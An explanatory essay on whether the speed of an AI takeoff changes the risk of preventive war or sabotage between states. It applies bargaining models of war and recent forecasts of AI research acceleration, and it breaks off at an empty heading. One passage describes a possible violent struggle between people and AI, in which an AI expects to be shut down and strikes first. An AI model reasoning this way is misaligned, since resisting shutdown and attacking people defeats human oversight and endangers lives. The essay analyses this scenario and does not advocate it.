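# Does the Speed of AI Takeoff Affect the Risk of Catastrophic Conflict, and Is a Middle Speed the Most Dangerous?

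## The question and the terms it uses

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers on AI strategy disagree about how long this would take, with expectations ranging from days to decades, and about how it would affect relations between states. A country that came out of a takeoff far ahead might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or group of rivals could resist it. A rival that saw this coming might attack while it still could. How does the danger of such an attack, and of other large conflicts during the takeoff, depend on the takeoff's speed?

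One hypothesis is that a middle speed is the most dangerous. If a takeoff lasts decades, rivals can copy the leader, catch up or negotiate, and no one loses so much in a single year that war looks attractive. If it lasts days, the losing side learns of it too late to act. If it lasts months or a few years, the losing side can see the change coming and has time to strike, but perhaps not to catch up or build a treaty it trusts. Under this hypothesis, the risk of catastrophic conflict rises and then falls as takeoff speed increases. A relationship that changes direction like this is called nonmonotonic.

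Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, comes close to saying that a middle speed is the most dangerous. He considers how China would respond to an American project to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work). If takeoff is too fast, China may be caught unawares, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. A takeoff of months to years probably gives China time to notice and respond. Delaney offers this as a reason to think that China would see the danger in time, but he does not infer from it how the risk of war varies with takeoff speed. Having time to respond does not by itself make war most likely, because China could respond with a threat that successfully deters the United States.

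### Takeoff speed

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) defined the speed of takeoff as the time between the first near human-level AI and AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They also allowed a second endpoint, when AI does almost all economically productive work. The two endpoints could be years apart because building the robots and factories takes time, so the same events might count as fast under one definition and slow under the other.

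Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, marks the ends more exactly. His takeoff starts when a machine roughly matches a representative human adult who has the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. It finishes at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of humanity. Somewhere on the way the system may pass what he calls the crossover, after which it does most of the work of improving itself. He then sorts takeoffs by length:

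- slow: decades or centuries
- moderate: months or years
- fast: minutes, hours or days

Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. Their dividing line runs through the middle of Bostrom's moderate band, where the hypothesis puts the peak risk. They conclude that slow takeoffs are more desirable, but this cannot settle whether three years is more dangerous than thirty, because both count as slow. A later AI safety textbook, from the French centre CeSIA, reserves "fast" for days or even hours, while its slow takeoff might include an economy growing by 10 to 30 percent a year before accelerating further.

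Takeoff speed matters for war because it determines how much a government can do in the time available. That suggests calling a takeoff fast if it takes days or weeks, middle if it takes months to a few years, and slow if it takes decades. These boundaries are approximate, and a takeoff of eight years falls between middle and slow.

Bostrom stresses that the speed of a takeoff is separate from its date, since someone can think human-level AI is far off and still expect the advance from there to superintelligence to be very quick. The start of a takeoff is also hard to date. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a few researchers maintain human-level AI has already arrived. If those researchers are right, a takeoff of hours or days is already ruled out on Bostrom's measure, because more time than that has passed without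 strong superintelligence appearing. However, a takeoff that lasts years overall could still include a few weeks of very rapid progress, and a frightened rival may care more about those weeks than about the average speed.

### Preventive war, preemptive attack and windows

A power shift is a change in each side's chance of winning a war, or in what it could obtain by force. It strengthens a rising side and weakens a declining side. Much of the worry about takeoff and war is about what the declining side might do.

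A state that expects to fall behind a rival might start a preventive war, which means attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. *Preventive War* (Levy, 2011) sums up the reasoning as "better now than later" and includes limited strikes, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The particular dispute between the two states matters less than the declining state's fear of what its rival could demand once stronger. The rival cannot bind itself to hold back, which theorists of bargaining and war call the commitment problem.

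A preemptive attack, by contrast, is an attack on an enemy who seems about to strike. The preemptor would rather avoid war but, if one is coming, wants the advantage of moving first. Governments blur the distinction between preventive and preemptive attacks. Israeli officials described their June 2025 attack on Iran as preemptive, though its aim of keeping Iran from developing nuclear weapons fits the preventive definition better. In a takeoff, one state's plan for a preventive attack could lead to a preemptive one. If a state planned to destroy a rival's data centres before the balance of power shifted, the rival could anticipate this and attack first.

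A window is a limited time when attacking offers one side better prospects than it will later. This window of opportunity is usually a window of vulnerability for the other side. Leaders act on the windows they think they see, and they may see windows that don't exist. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the causes of war, a closely related belief, that whoever moves first gains a large advantage, is common but very rarely true.

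Power transition theory starts from a different place. A. F. K. Organski, who set it out in his textbook *World Politics* in 1958, held that a clear imbalance of power keeps the peace and that war becomes likely as a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the dominant state. He expected the weaker power to be the aggressor, whereas the preventive argument usually points to the declining leader. (Scholars dispute how well the theory fits past wars.)

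AI doesn't fit either account neatly, because the leading country may be the one pulling further ahead, in which case no country overtakes another. The weaker country could still have a motive for preventive war, since Levy argues that even a limited shift in power can trigger an attack. But he also observes that weaker states rarely launch preventive wars against stronger ones whose lead is growing, with Japan in 1941 an important exception. If the United States leads the takeoff and China is the weaker party, that pattern counts against the idea that a middle speed is the most dangerous.

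### Other shapes the curve might have

Risk might simply rise with speed, for two reasons Levy suggests. Leaders who are unsure how powerful a rival will become may treat the speed of its rise as a clue, and a quick shift leaves less time to arm, find allies or reach an accommodation. Neither reason implies that risk would fall at the highest speeds. The argument does require that an attack remain possible, and in the fastest cases the attack might have to come before the takeoff begins. Bostrom allows for this, noting that outsiders might intervene early if they believed a project was close to success.

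The risk of conflict might instead fall as takeoff gets faster. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay about a dominant state and its challenger, partly supports this view. It argues that in a fast takeoff one country gains a permanent lead and the weaker side has no feasible strike, so war probably becomes less likely. A slow takeoff leaves several states with comparable AI and hard-to-detect ways of intruding on each other's systems, which makes any agreement hard to enforce. But the essay leaves the risk in a slow takeoff uncertain, because a small lead is a weaker reason to strike and defence may eventually gain more from AI than offence does. A more mechanical argument that slower takeoffs are riskier is that they have more years in which a war can start.

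A flat curve would mean that speed hardly affects risk. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* supports something close to a flat curve, at a low level of risk. It argues that militaries adapt to each other, so even a perfect intelligence would find few easy victories, and that preventive and preemptive conflict over AI should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers agree with this view. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani stress that a nuclear first strike would have to be almost certain to succeed, because one that was 95 percent effective would leave the stakes unchanged. They accept that a very fast takeoff could open dangerous windows of vulnerability, so their view fits a gently sloping curve better than a flat one.

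The risk of conflict could also peak at more than one speed. A cyberattack takes less preparation than an invasion, so sabotage and war may be most likely at different speeds, and a struggle between people and AI systems might be most likely at a third. This is conjecture, but it is hard to rule out, and if it is right, there may be no single most dangerous speed.

### Incentive, probability and damage

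Part of the disagreement over shape comes from the vertical axis, because "risk" can mean at least three things. The incentive to attack is how much better off a party expects to be if it attacks than if it waits. The probability of attack is the chance that someone does attack, counted over the whole takeoff and not per year. Expected damage multiplies the probability of each kind of conflict by the harm it would do, and adds up the results:

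expected damage = p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + p₃D₃ + …

where p is the probability of one kind of conflict and D is its damage.

Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), treated the preventive motive as an intermediate step between a changing balance of power and war. The motive often does not lead to war. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China from acquiring nuclear weapons. Delaney's estimates for AI also leave a gap between motive and action. He estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he estimates only about a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months.

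The incentive for conflict could therefore keep rising with takeoff speed even as the probability of conflict falls at the fastest speeds, because nobody could act on the incentive in time. If one person draws a rising line and another draws a hump, they may differ only in whether they are plotting incentive or probability.

Expected damage can also rise while the probability of attack falls. Delaney lists possible Chinese actions in order of severity: cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, deniable physical sabotage, assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the continental United States. He thinks likelihood falls steeply as severity rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at one takeoff speed there is a 40 percent chance of sabotage, which would do 1 unit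 of damage, and a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, which would do 1,000. The chance of some attack is 41 percent (treating the two as alternatives), and the expected damage is 10.4 units. At another speed, the chances are 10 percent and 2 percent. The chance of some attack is much lower, at 12 percent, but the expected damage is nearly twice as high, at 20.1 units. Nuclear war accounts for almost all the expected damage at both speeds, and its probability would also be the hardest to estimate.

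A slow takeoff might show the reverse pattern. The Metasophist imagines a long war of attrition, with countless intrusions too small to detect, meant to wear down a competitor's economy. Some attack would then be close to certain, but catastrophe might still be unlikely.

### Which conflicts count, and between whom

A war between major powers is the clearest case of catastrophic conflict. Large-scale sabotage also counts when it could escalate to such a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to disable any rival's AI projects through sabotage if it makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Sabotaging a training run is not catastrophic in itself. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate, with catastrophe following if the negotiations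 fail.

The third case is a violent struggle between humans and AI systems. Rendall and colleagues describe how one could start even if both sides would prefer to cooperate. People fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, the AI anticipates that they may try to shut it down, and both therefore have a reason to strike first. On this account, people would have a chance to stop such a system only before it reached superintelligence, so the fight would happen during the takeoff.

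The parties to the conflict are usually states, above all the United States and China. Delaney points out that the two could swap roles, and that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage because it has no other way to compete. Companies and other non-state actors could also be involved. Bostrom expects that in a moderate takeoff a government might nationalise a private project or shut it down, and some writers cited by Rendall and colleagues think that a non-state actor with the first superintelligence could take over the world.

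Domination without a fight is not a conflict in this sense, however bad it may be. This distinction matters most for fast takeoffs, where Bostrom warns that "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost". If war is unlikely in a fast takeoff because one party wins before anyone can resist, the low risk of conflict is not a reason to prefer a fast takeoff.

### The evidence

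No dataset relates takeoff speed to war, so an answer has to draw on literatures that developed separately and mostly addressed other subjects. Research on preventive war rests on historical cases. Levy describes it as a set of separate hypotheses more than a developed theory, and says only that the speed of a power shift "might" be important. Cotton-Barratt and Ord preferred slow takeoffs because these would give safety researchers more time, spread concern through society and probably keep power more dispersed. They did not list avoiding war as a reason, although they did think dispersed power would preserve something closer to the existing balance.

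Ten years later, Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024) addressed this connection directly. He argued that faster technological change probably gives states more private information about their own strength, and that a state that believes it has a hidden advantage may risk war. He thought this was rarely a major cause of war and expected that to remain true during a takeoff. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found the effects of advanced AI on international relations very hard to predict.

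Past cases provide some evidence about power shifts that take years or decades. Bostrom notes that no transformation as large as the one he describes has ever happened at a fast or even a moderate pace, but smaller shifts have. For example, Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, the year after a Czech arms sale promised to strengthen the Egyptian army. No past shift took only a few days, so the claim that risk falls on the right-hand side of the hump rests on reasoning alone.

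## How growth in AI capability becomes a shift in power

Rapid AI progress shifts power between two countries only if it speeds up one country's research before the other's, the resulting lead lasts, and the leader turns it into weapons or industry that raise its chance of winning a war. Each step takes time, and a rival can interfere with most of them. If the United States and China improved their AI at the same rate from the same starting point, both might become far more dangerous, but neither would gain on the other.

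### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, L months behind. If capability doubles every d months, then

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(L/d)

The same lag is worth far more when capability grows quickly:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage over a rival six months behind | Leader's advantage over a rival one month behind |
|---|---|---|
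| 2 years | 1.19 times | 1.03 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.12 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 times |

If two countries have AI that doubles in capability every six months, and the rival is six months behind, the leader's AI is twice as capable. The leader then automates its AI research, and its AI begins to double every month. Over the next six months, the leader's AI becomes 64 times as capable as it was while the rival's only doubles, so the ratio between them rises from 2 to 64. If the rival had copied the leader's methods on the first day and accelerated too, the ratio would have stayed at 2 and the lag would have shrunk to one month. The leader's AI improves at the same pace in both cases, but the balance between the two countries changes only in the first.

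The leader's advantage also depends on the shape of growth. If capability grows exponentially and a rival stays a fixed time behind, the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's stays constant. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio rises, and if it is slower, the ratio falls towards 1. If the leader's progress stops, a rival six months behind catches up six months later. A takeoff that ends in a plateau might therefore give the leader only a temporary advantage, and its importance would depend on how the leader used it.

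"Capability" has no agreed unit, which limits what we can infer from the ratios. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that many recent models measure AI's efficiency, not its intelligence. On that measure, a 64-fold lead means the leader can run 64 times as many AI workers on the same hardware. That would be an enormous research advantage, but it is not the same as 64 times the military strength.

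### How quickly AI research is speeding up

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work inside the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much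 of the reasoning.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a figure that the company gave for its Claude models in September. Even if that 26 percent took no time and everything else went on as before, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to help with the remaining 74 percent as well.

Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would have been otherwise. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent. They now expect that in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's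 best human researchers working without AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) found that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

Both forecasts rely on METR's study of a single company, so they are not independent. They can also change a lot in a short time. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. A much simpler model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), gave a median date of late 2032 for the near-complete automation of AI research, but this was nine months before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

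Those forecasts are mostly about when a takeoff might start. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* also depicted how long one might last, with one year between full coding automation and superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its model to account for developers having to train a new AI before they benefit from most software improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead, one of its forecasters, also thought that automating research on computer hardware would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, measuring from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Both considerations make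 a takeoff of months to a few years more likely, and that is the range in which conflict would be most likely if the hypothesis is right.

### Why an intelligence explosion might fizzle or flatten

The fastest scenarios depend on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software and the better AI then improves it further. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, this requires each doubling of research effort to at least double the software's performance, many times over. Otherwise, the first generation of AI systems doing research might make its successor twice as good, the second might manage only a 1.5-fold improvement, and the gains would dwindle. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that software has usually met this condition, and they put the chance of an accelerating loop at about 50%.

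MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that, even without the loop, AI will more likely than not bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. AI research effort is growing by a factor of at least 25 a year, while human research effort is growing by about 4 percent. Once the two are equal, the combined total would need only to double each year to produce that much progress. Their estimate allows for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment.

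*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2025), which Rendall and colleagues list among the strongest criticisms of the growth assumptions, argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not shown that such growth is plausible, since ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances and a process with many parts can be held up by its slowest part. Two years ago this was mostly an argument about what might happen. METR's findings now make it hard to maintain that AI barely speeds up AI research, but they don't refute Thorstad, because a doubling of the pace could still be a one-off gain.

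Ord accepts that growth might be explosive but questions how explosive. A common model sets the rate of improvement equal to kA^r, where A is the AI's capability and k and r are constants. If r is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Nobody expects this literally, but the model suggests extremely rapid growth just before that date. Ord objects that AI improves in rounds, each of which takes a certain time, called the generation time. Unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, capability can grow faster than exponentially but cannot reach infinity at a finite date.

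Ord retells an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that shows the difference this makes. AI systems working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. Speed then doubles only five times by the end of year four, a 32-fold increase, and each later doubling takes another three months. A rival six months behind would then face a leader 4 times as capable. The gap could still be much wider if each round more than doubled capability, and Ord warns that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

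### How far China is behind

Published measures of the gap between American and Chinese models seem to contradict each other. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. Two months later, 祁 (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, reported in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?") that the top American model scored 65 and the top Chinese model 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a gap of 28 percent.

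Much of the change came from the test itself, which Artificial Analysis made harder at the end of October by adding scientific research, real software engineering and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. The Chinese model that now ranks twelfth ranked fourth on the old version. 祁 thinks the new test is fairer and may have exposed a gap that older tests missed. That seems plausible, because the leader has little room to show its advantage when a test is too easy.

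Measuring the gap in time avoids part of this problem and fits the formula better. The AI Futures Project put the gap at about seven months in August 2026, using an index that combines many tests. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months. The same lag means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If the leading American companies all progressed at twice their old pace and China stayed seven months behind, the gap in capability would equal 14 months of progress at the old pace.

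### Copying and theft

China might not stay seven months behind. Its companies have followed American ones quickly in the past, which 祁 attributes to their own advances in algorithms and efficiency as well as to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. American companies are now trying to restrict distillation, but Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of capable Chinese developers against three American leaders, so the next imitator could come from many places.

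Theft could close the gap faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that American companies might build up an algorithmic advantage equivalent to having 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, and then lose it to Chinese spies. Lifland and colleagues still think that if an American company soon trains an AI able to replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal the method for training it and perhaps the model itself. Aschenbrenner worried that China would then run its own intelligence explosion with less caution. In that case China, which had looked like the declining side, might overtake the United States.

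A country that steals a model still needs chips to run it. The AI Futures Project estimates, with little confidence, that China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. China could therefore run fewer copies of the same model than the United States, and test fewer ideas for improving it. Aschenbrenner expected this disadvantage to shrink, because the largest data centres need a lot of electricity and China had built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

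Theft also takes time, so spying that could almost erase a lead in a slow takeoff would leave a large one in a fast takeoff. Suppose a rival always needs three months to steal the latest advance and put it to use. The leader is then 1.09 times as capable as the rival if capability doubles every two years, 1.41 times if it doubles every six months, and 8 times if it doubles every month.

### From better AI to military strength

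A large lead in AI shifts power only if the leader can use it to coerce or defeat a rival. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years would be decisive. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000, although the two sides fielded comparable numbers of troops and weapons. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

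Aschenbrenner's figures are only partly consistent. If AI packs a century of military progress into a decade, each year's lead equals ten years of progress at the old rate. A lead of two or three years then matches the coalition's 20-to-30-year advantage over Iraq, but a one-year lead equals only ten years and a six-month lead only five. For a six-month lead to match that advantage, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as it used to. Aschenbrenner does allow that a lead of only months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid.

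The comparison also leaves out the time between inventing a weapon and fielding it. The coalition won with weapons it had already built and trained its soldiers to use. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite, including the political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre, stress that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before armed forces can integrate them. A billion AI engineers might design a better missile in an afternoon, but someone would still have to test it and build a factory to produce it.

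AI could also speed up industrial production. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion" in which robots build more robots, power plants and chip factories with little human labour. They expect it to start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. Aschenbrenner suggests that economies might grow by tens of percent a year. At 30 percent a year, a country whose boom began six months before its rival's would gain an advantage of only about 14 percent. Even if its industry doubled every year, the advantage would be 41 percent, which a rival could offset by starting with an industrial base 50 percent larger. The same six-month head start that produces a 64-fold lead in software may therefore produce only a modest lead in tanks, ships and missile interceptors.

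Some uses of AI need much less industry. Aschenbrenner argues that months could be enough, citing hacking that could shut down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and new biological weapons. (He also thinks superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrents, which Fearon disputes.) A cyberattack needs computers and access to the target, so an AI lead might turn into offensive cyber power within weeks. A defender could respond by disconnecting important systems or using its own, weaker AI to find and fix their flaws. If a takeoff lasts only weeks or months, weapons that need this little industry are probably the only new ones that could affect a war in that time.

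The last step is to convert strength into a chance of victory. Economists who model conflict often assume that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength. For two countries that start out equal, a 14 percent advantage raises the leader's chance from 50 to 53 percent, a 41 percent advantage to 59 percent, and a 64-fold advantage to 98 percent. Real wars also depend on geography, allies and what each side is trying to achieve, so these percentages are only illustrations. But they suggest that the kind of weapon matters a great deal. A fast takeoff could overturn the military balance almost as soon as the software gap opens if AI superiority works mainly through hacking. If it works mainly through factories and armies, the balance may hardly move for a year or more, and until then the country that is behind in AI keeps most of its ability to fight.

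## Why faster shifts of power make preventive war more attractive

A country that is falling behind can bargain while it is still strong, instead of attacking or giving in. Because war harms both sides, some bargain should usually suit them better than fighting. A power shift is dangerous because it can leave the rising side unable to make an offer its rival believes.

### Why war is a puzzle

Wars keep happening even though they cause great losses. Some leaders misjudge those losses, and others gain from war while soldiers and citizens suffer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) sets those cases aside and asks why two governments that weigh the losses and risks sensibly would ever fight each other.

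He imagines two people who have to divide $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of winning the whole $100. On average, a fight leaves each of them with $30, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, such as $31 and $69. Such splits exist because a fight would cost the two of them $40 in total.

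There is also room for a deal when one side is stronger. Suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A and B the amounts a and b, measured as shares of what is at stake. On average, fighting gives A p − a and gives B 1 − p − b. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

p − a and p + b

If A grows stronger, it can expect a larger share. The range of acceptable deals shifts in A's favor, but its width is still a + b unless A is already close to getting everything. An imbalance of power therefore doesn't explain why the two sides fight, though it does explain how much each gets.

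This result assumes that neither side likes to gamble with everything it has, and that the two can divide whatever they are fighting over. Two countries cannot each hold half of a decisive strategic advantage from AI, but Fearon doubts that indivisibility is often the real obstacle to a deal, because governments can add payments or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. A country leading in AI could similarly offer its rival access to its models or a share of the new wealth, but getting the rival to believe the offer would be harder than finding something to offer.

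Fearon finds two convincing explanations for war between sensible governments. One is that each side has secrets and reasons to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, which arises when one side will later have a reason to break a bargain. Preventive war comes from the commitment problem, so it can happen even if neither side has secrets.

### Why the rising side cannot promise restraint

Suppose two countries are equally strong today, but everyone knows that one of them will be much stronger next year.

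1. Today the rising side wants to avoid a war, because it might lose. It offers the declining side generous terms, for this year and every year after.
2. Next year the rising side is stronger. It could now get more by force than the agreement gives it, so it demands new terms.
3. The declining side would now do worse by fighting than by accepting, so it accepts.
4. The declining side can foresee all of this today. It therefore compares a war now with one year of generous terms followed by many years of bad ones.

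If the expected loss is large enough, the declining side attacks. Both countries would have preferred the original agreement, but nobody could enforce it.

Preventive war can happen even if the rising side is not unusually greedy or secretive. In Fearon's account, the two sides understand each other's motives and agree about who is stronger. The declining side fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it does not expect an invasion. Fearon's example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of influence over the price of oil. China could likewise fear an American superintelligence without expecting an American attack, if Chinese leaders thought they would have to accept whatever terms the United States set.

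The declining side also has a commitment problem. Its threat to fight next year rather than accept worse terms is hard to believe, because by then it will be better off giving in than fighting. If it could bind itself to carry out the threat, the rising side could not use its new strength to get better terms, and the declining side would have no reason to attack now.

Fearon uses the origins of the First World War to show why a rising power's promise of restraint may not be credible. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and their Austrian allies feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there to avoid an attack. But a stronger Russia would have been tempted to pursue a somewhat more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to tolerate it. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, though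 he does not think it caused the war by itself.

A rising side can sometimes avoid a preventive war by limiting its own future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, gives the example of states that abandon arms programmes for this reason. The calculations below leave out such bargains and treat fighting as the only way to stop the power shift.

### How large a one-year shift has to be

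In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) works out how large a shift in power must be before no bargain can hold. In his model of preventive war, a rising side and a declining side divide benefits each year. Either can start a war, and the winner takes all the benefits from then on.

Everything the two sides will ever divide has a total value of 1. A benefit that arrives next year is worth δ times as much as the same benefit today, so if δ is 0.95, $100 next year is worth $95 now. This year's benefits then make up 1 − δ of the total, or 5 percent, and all later years make up the other 95 percent. The rising side's chance of winning a war is p this year and p + Δ next year. War costs the rising side a and the declining side b, as before.

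- If the declining side attacks now, it can expect 1 − p − b.
- If it waits, it can at best receive all of this year's benefits, which are worth 1 − δ.
- From next year on, the rising side can secure p + Δ − a by fighting, and it will not settle for less. That leaves at most 1 − p − Δ + a for the declining side.

The declining side therefore prefers to attack if

1 − p − b > (1 − δ) + δ(1 − p − Δ + a)

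which simplifies to

δΔ > (1 − δ)p + b + δa

When δ is close to 1, this is almost the same as Δ > a + b. Peace fails if the one-year shift in what a side can secure by force is larger than the surplus that peace saves, which is the same room for a deal as in Fearon's example. If war costs each side 20 percent of the stakes and future years count almost fully, peace fails only if the rising side's chance of winning jumps by more than 40 percentage points in one year. With δ at 0.95 and an even contest today, the jump has to be about 44 points.

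Powell also proves a more general version, which doesn't depend on how the two sides bargain or who makes the offers. No division can satisfy both sides if what the declining side can secure by force today, plus the present value of what the rising side will be able to secure by force next year, exceeds everything there is to divide. Powell finds the same logic in models of coups, civil wars and political parties that expect to lose office, where a temporarily strong group uses its power before losing it.

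The rising side would like to offer more to avoid war, because peace saves resources and it would keep some of them. But it cannot hand over more this year than exists this year, and the declining side has no reason to trust promises about later years. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell lets the size of each year's benefits vary and shows that fighting is more likely in years when they are small, because the rising side then has less to offer. Loans or foreign aid could ease the problem by making more available at once.

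An AI takeoff might make such payments especially difficult. Most of the wealth from superintelligence would arrive after the power shift, so the leading country could not use it to pay its rival beforehand. It could hand over some things early, such as advanced chips or access to its models, but these would also strengthen the rival and reduce the leader's advantage.

Powell doubts that shifts large enough to meet his condition happen often. States partly control their own power, and a country that is falling behind can spend a larger share of its resources on weapons. The best statistical evidence for the mechanism comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose control make their policies harder to reverse. But a few seats can move power between parties in a legislature overnight, while armies rarely gain or lose strength that quickly. Powell suspects that uneven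 economic growth has shifted military power too slowly to cause wars in this way. A takeoff could be an exception, but only to the extent that a lead in AI quickly becomes military strength.

### Shifts that take several years

Looking only one year ahead can hide a danger that builds up gradually. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning a war grows steadily from 50 to 95 percent over five years, and a war would destroy 10 percent of the stakes. By fighting today, the declining side can secure half of the remaining 90 percent, or 0.45 of the stakes. Next year the rising side will have a 59 percent chance of winning and can secure 0.53 by fighting, worth about 0.50 today. These claims add up to 0.95, which is less than 1, so the one-year comparison gives no reason to expect war.

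At the end of the five years, however, the rising side will be able to secure 0.855, which is worth 0.66 today. Adding the declining side's 0.45 gives 1.11, which is more than there is to divide, so at least one side will prefer to fight at some point.

Krainin (2015) derived a condition for war that takes in long-term changes of this kind, and concluded that fairly slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist. A simple case needs only five quantities:

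- pL is the rising side's chance of victory before the shift.
- pH is its chance of victory after the shift.
- T is the length of the shift in years.
- d is the share of the stakes that war destroys.
- δ is the yearly discount factor.

If the declining side attacks at the start, it can expect (1 − pL)(1 − d). If peace lasts until the shift is complete, the rising side can then secure pH(1 − d) by fighting. Seen from the start, this is worth δ^T × pH(1 − d), and any lasting peace must give the rising side at least that much. The declining side can therefore get no more from peace than 1 − δ^T × pH(1 − d). It would rather attack than accept even the best possible peace if

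(1 − pL)(1 − d) > 1 − δ^T × pH(1 − d)

Dividing both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

δ^T × pH − pL > d/(1 − d)

Peace cannot last when the inequality holds. The left-hand side measures the shift in power, with the rising side's later strength discounted because it lies in the future. The right-hand side depends only on how destructive war is.

Krainin's other main conclusion is that a power shift may cause war only after a delay. Suppose two countries remain evenly matched for ten years, and then one gains 45 percentage points in a single year. If war destroys 20 percent of the stakes, the condition fails when applied to the first and eleventh years, because the gain is so far away, but it holds easily once the gain is only a year away. The declining side does best by enjoying good terms for most of the decade and attacking just before the shift. A long and peaceful AI race would therefore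 be weak evidence that the takeoff itself will be peaceful.

### A worked example

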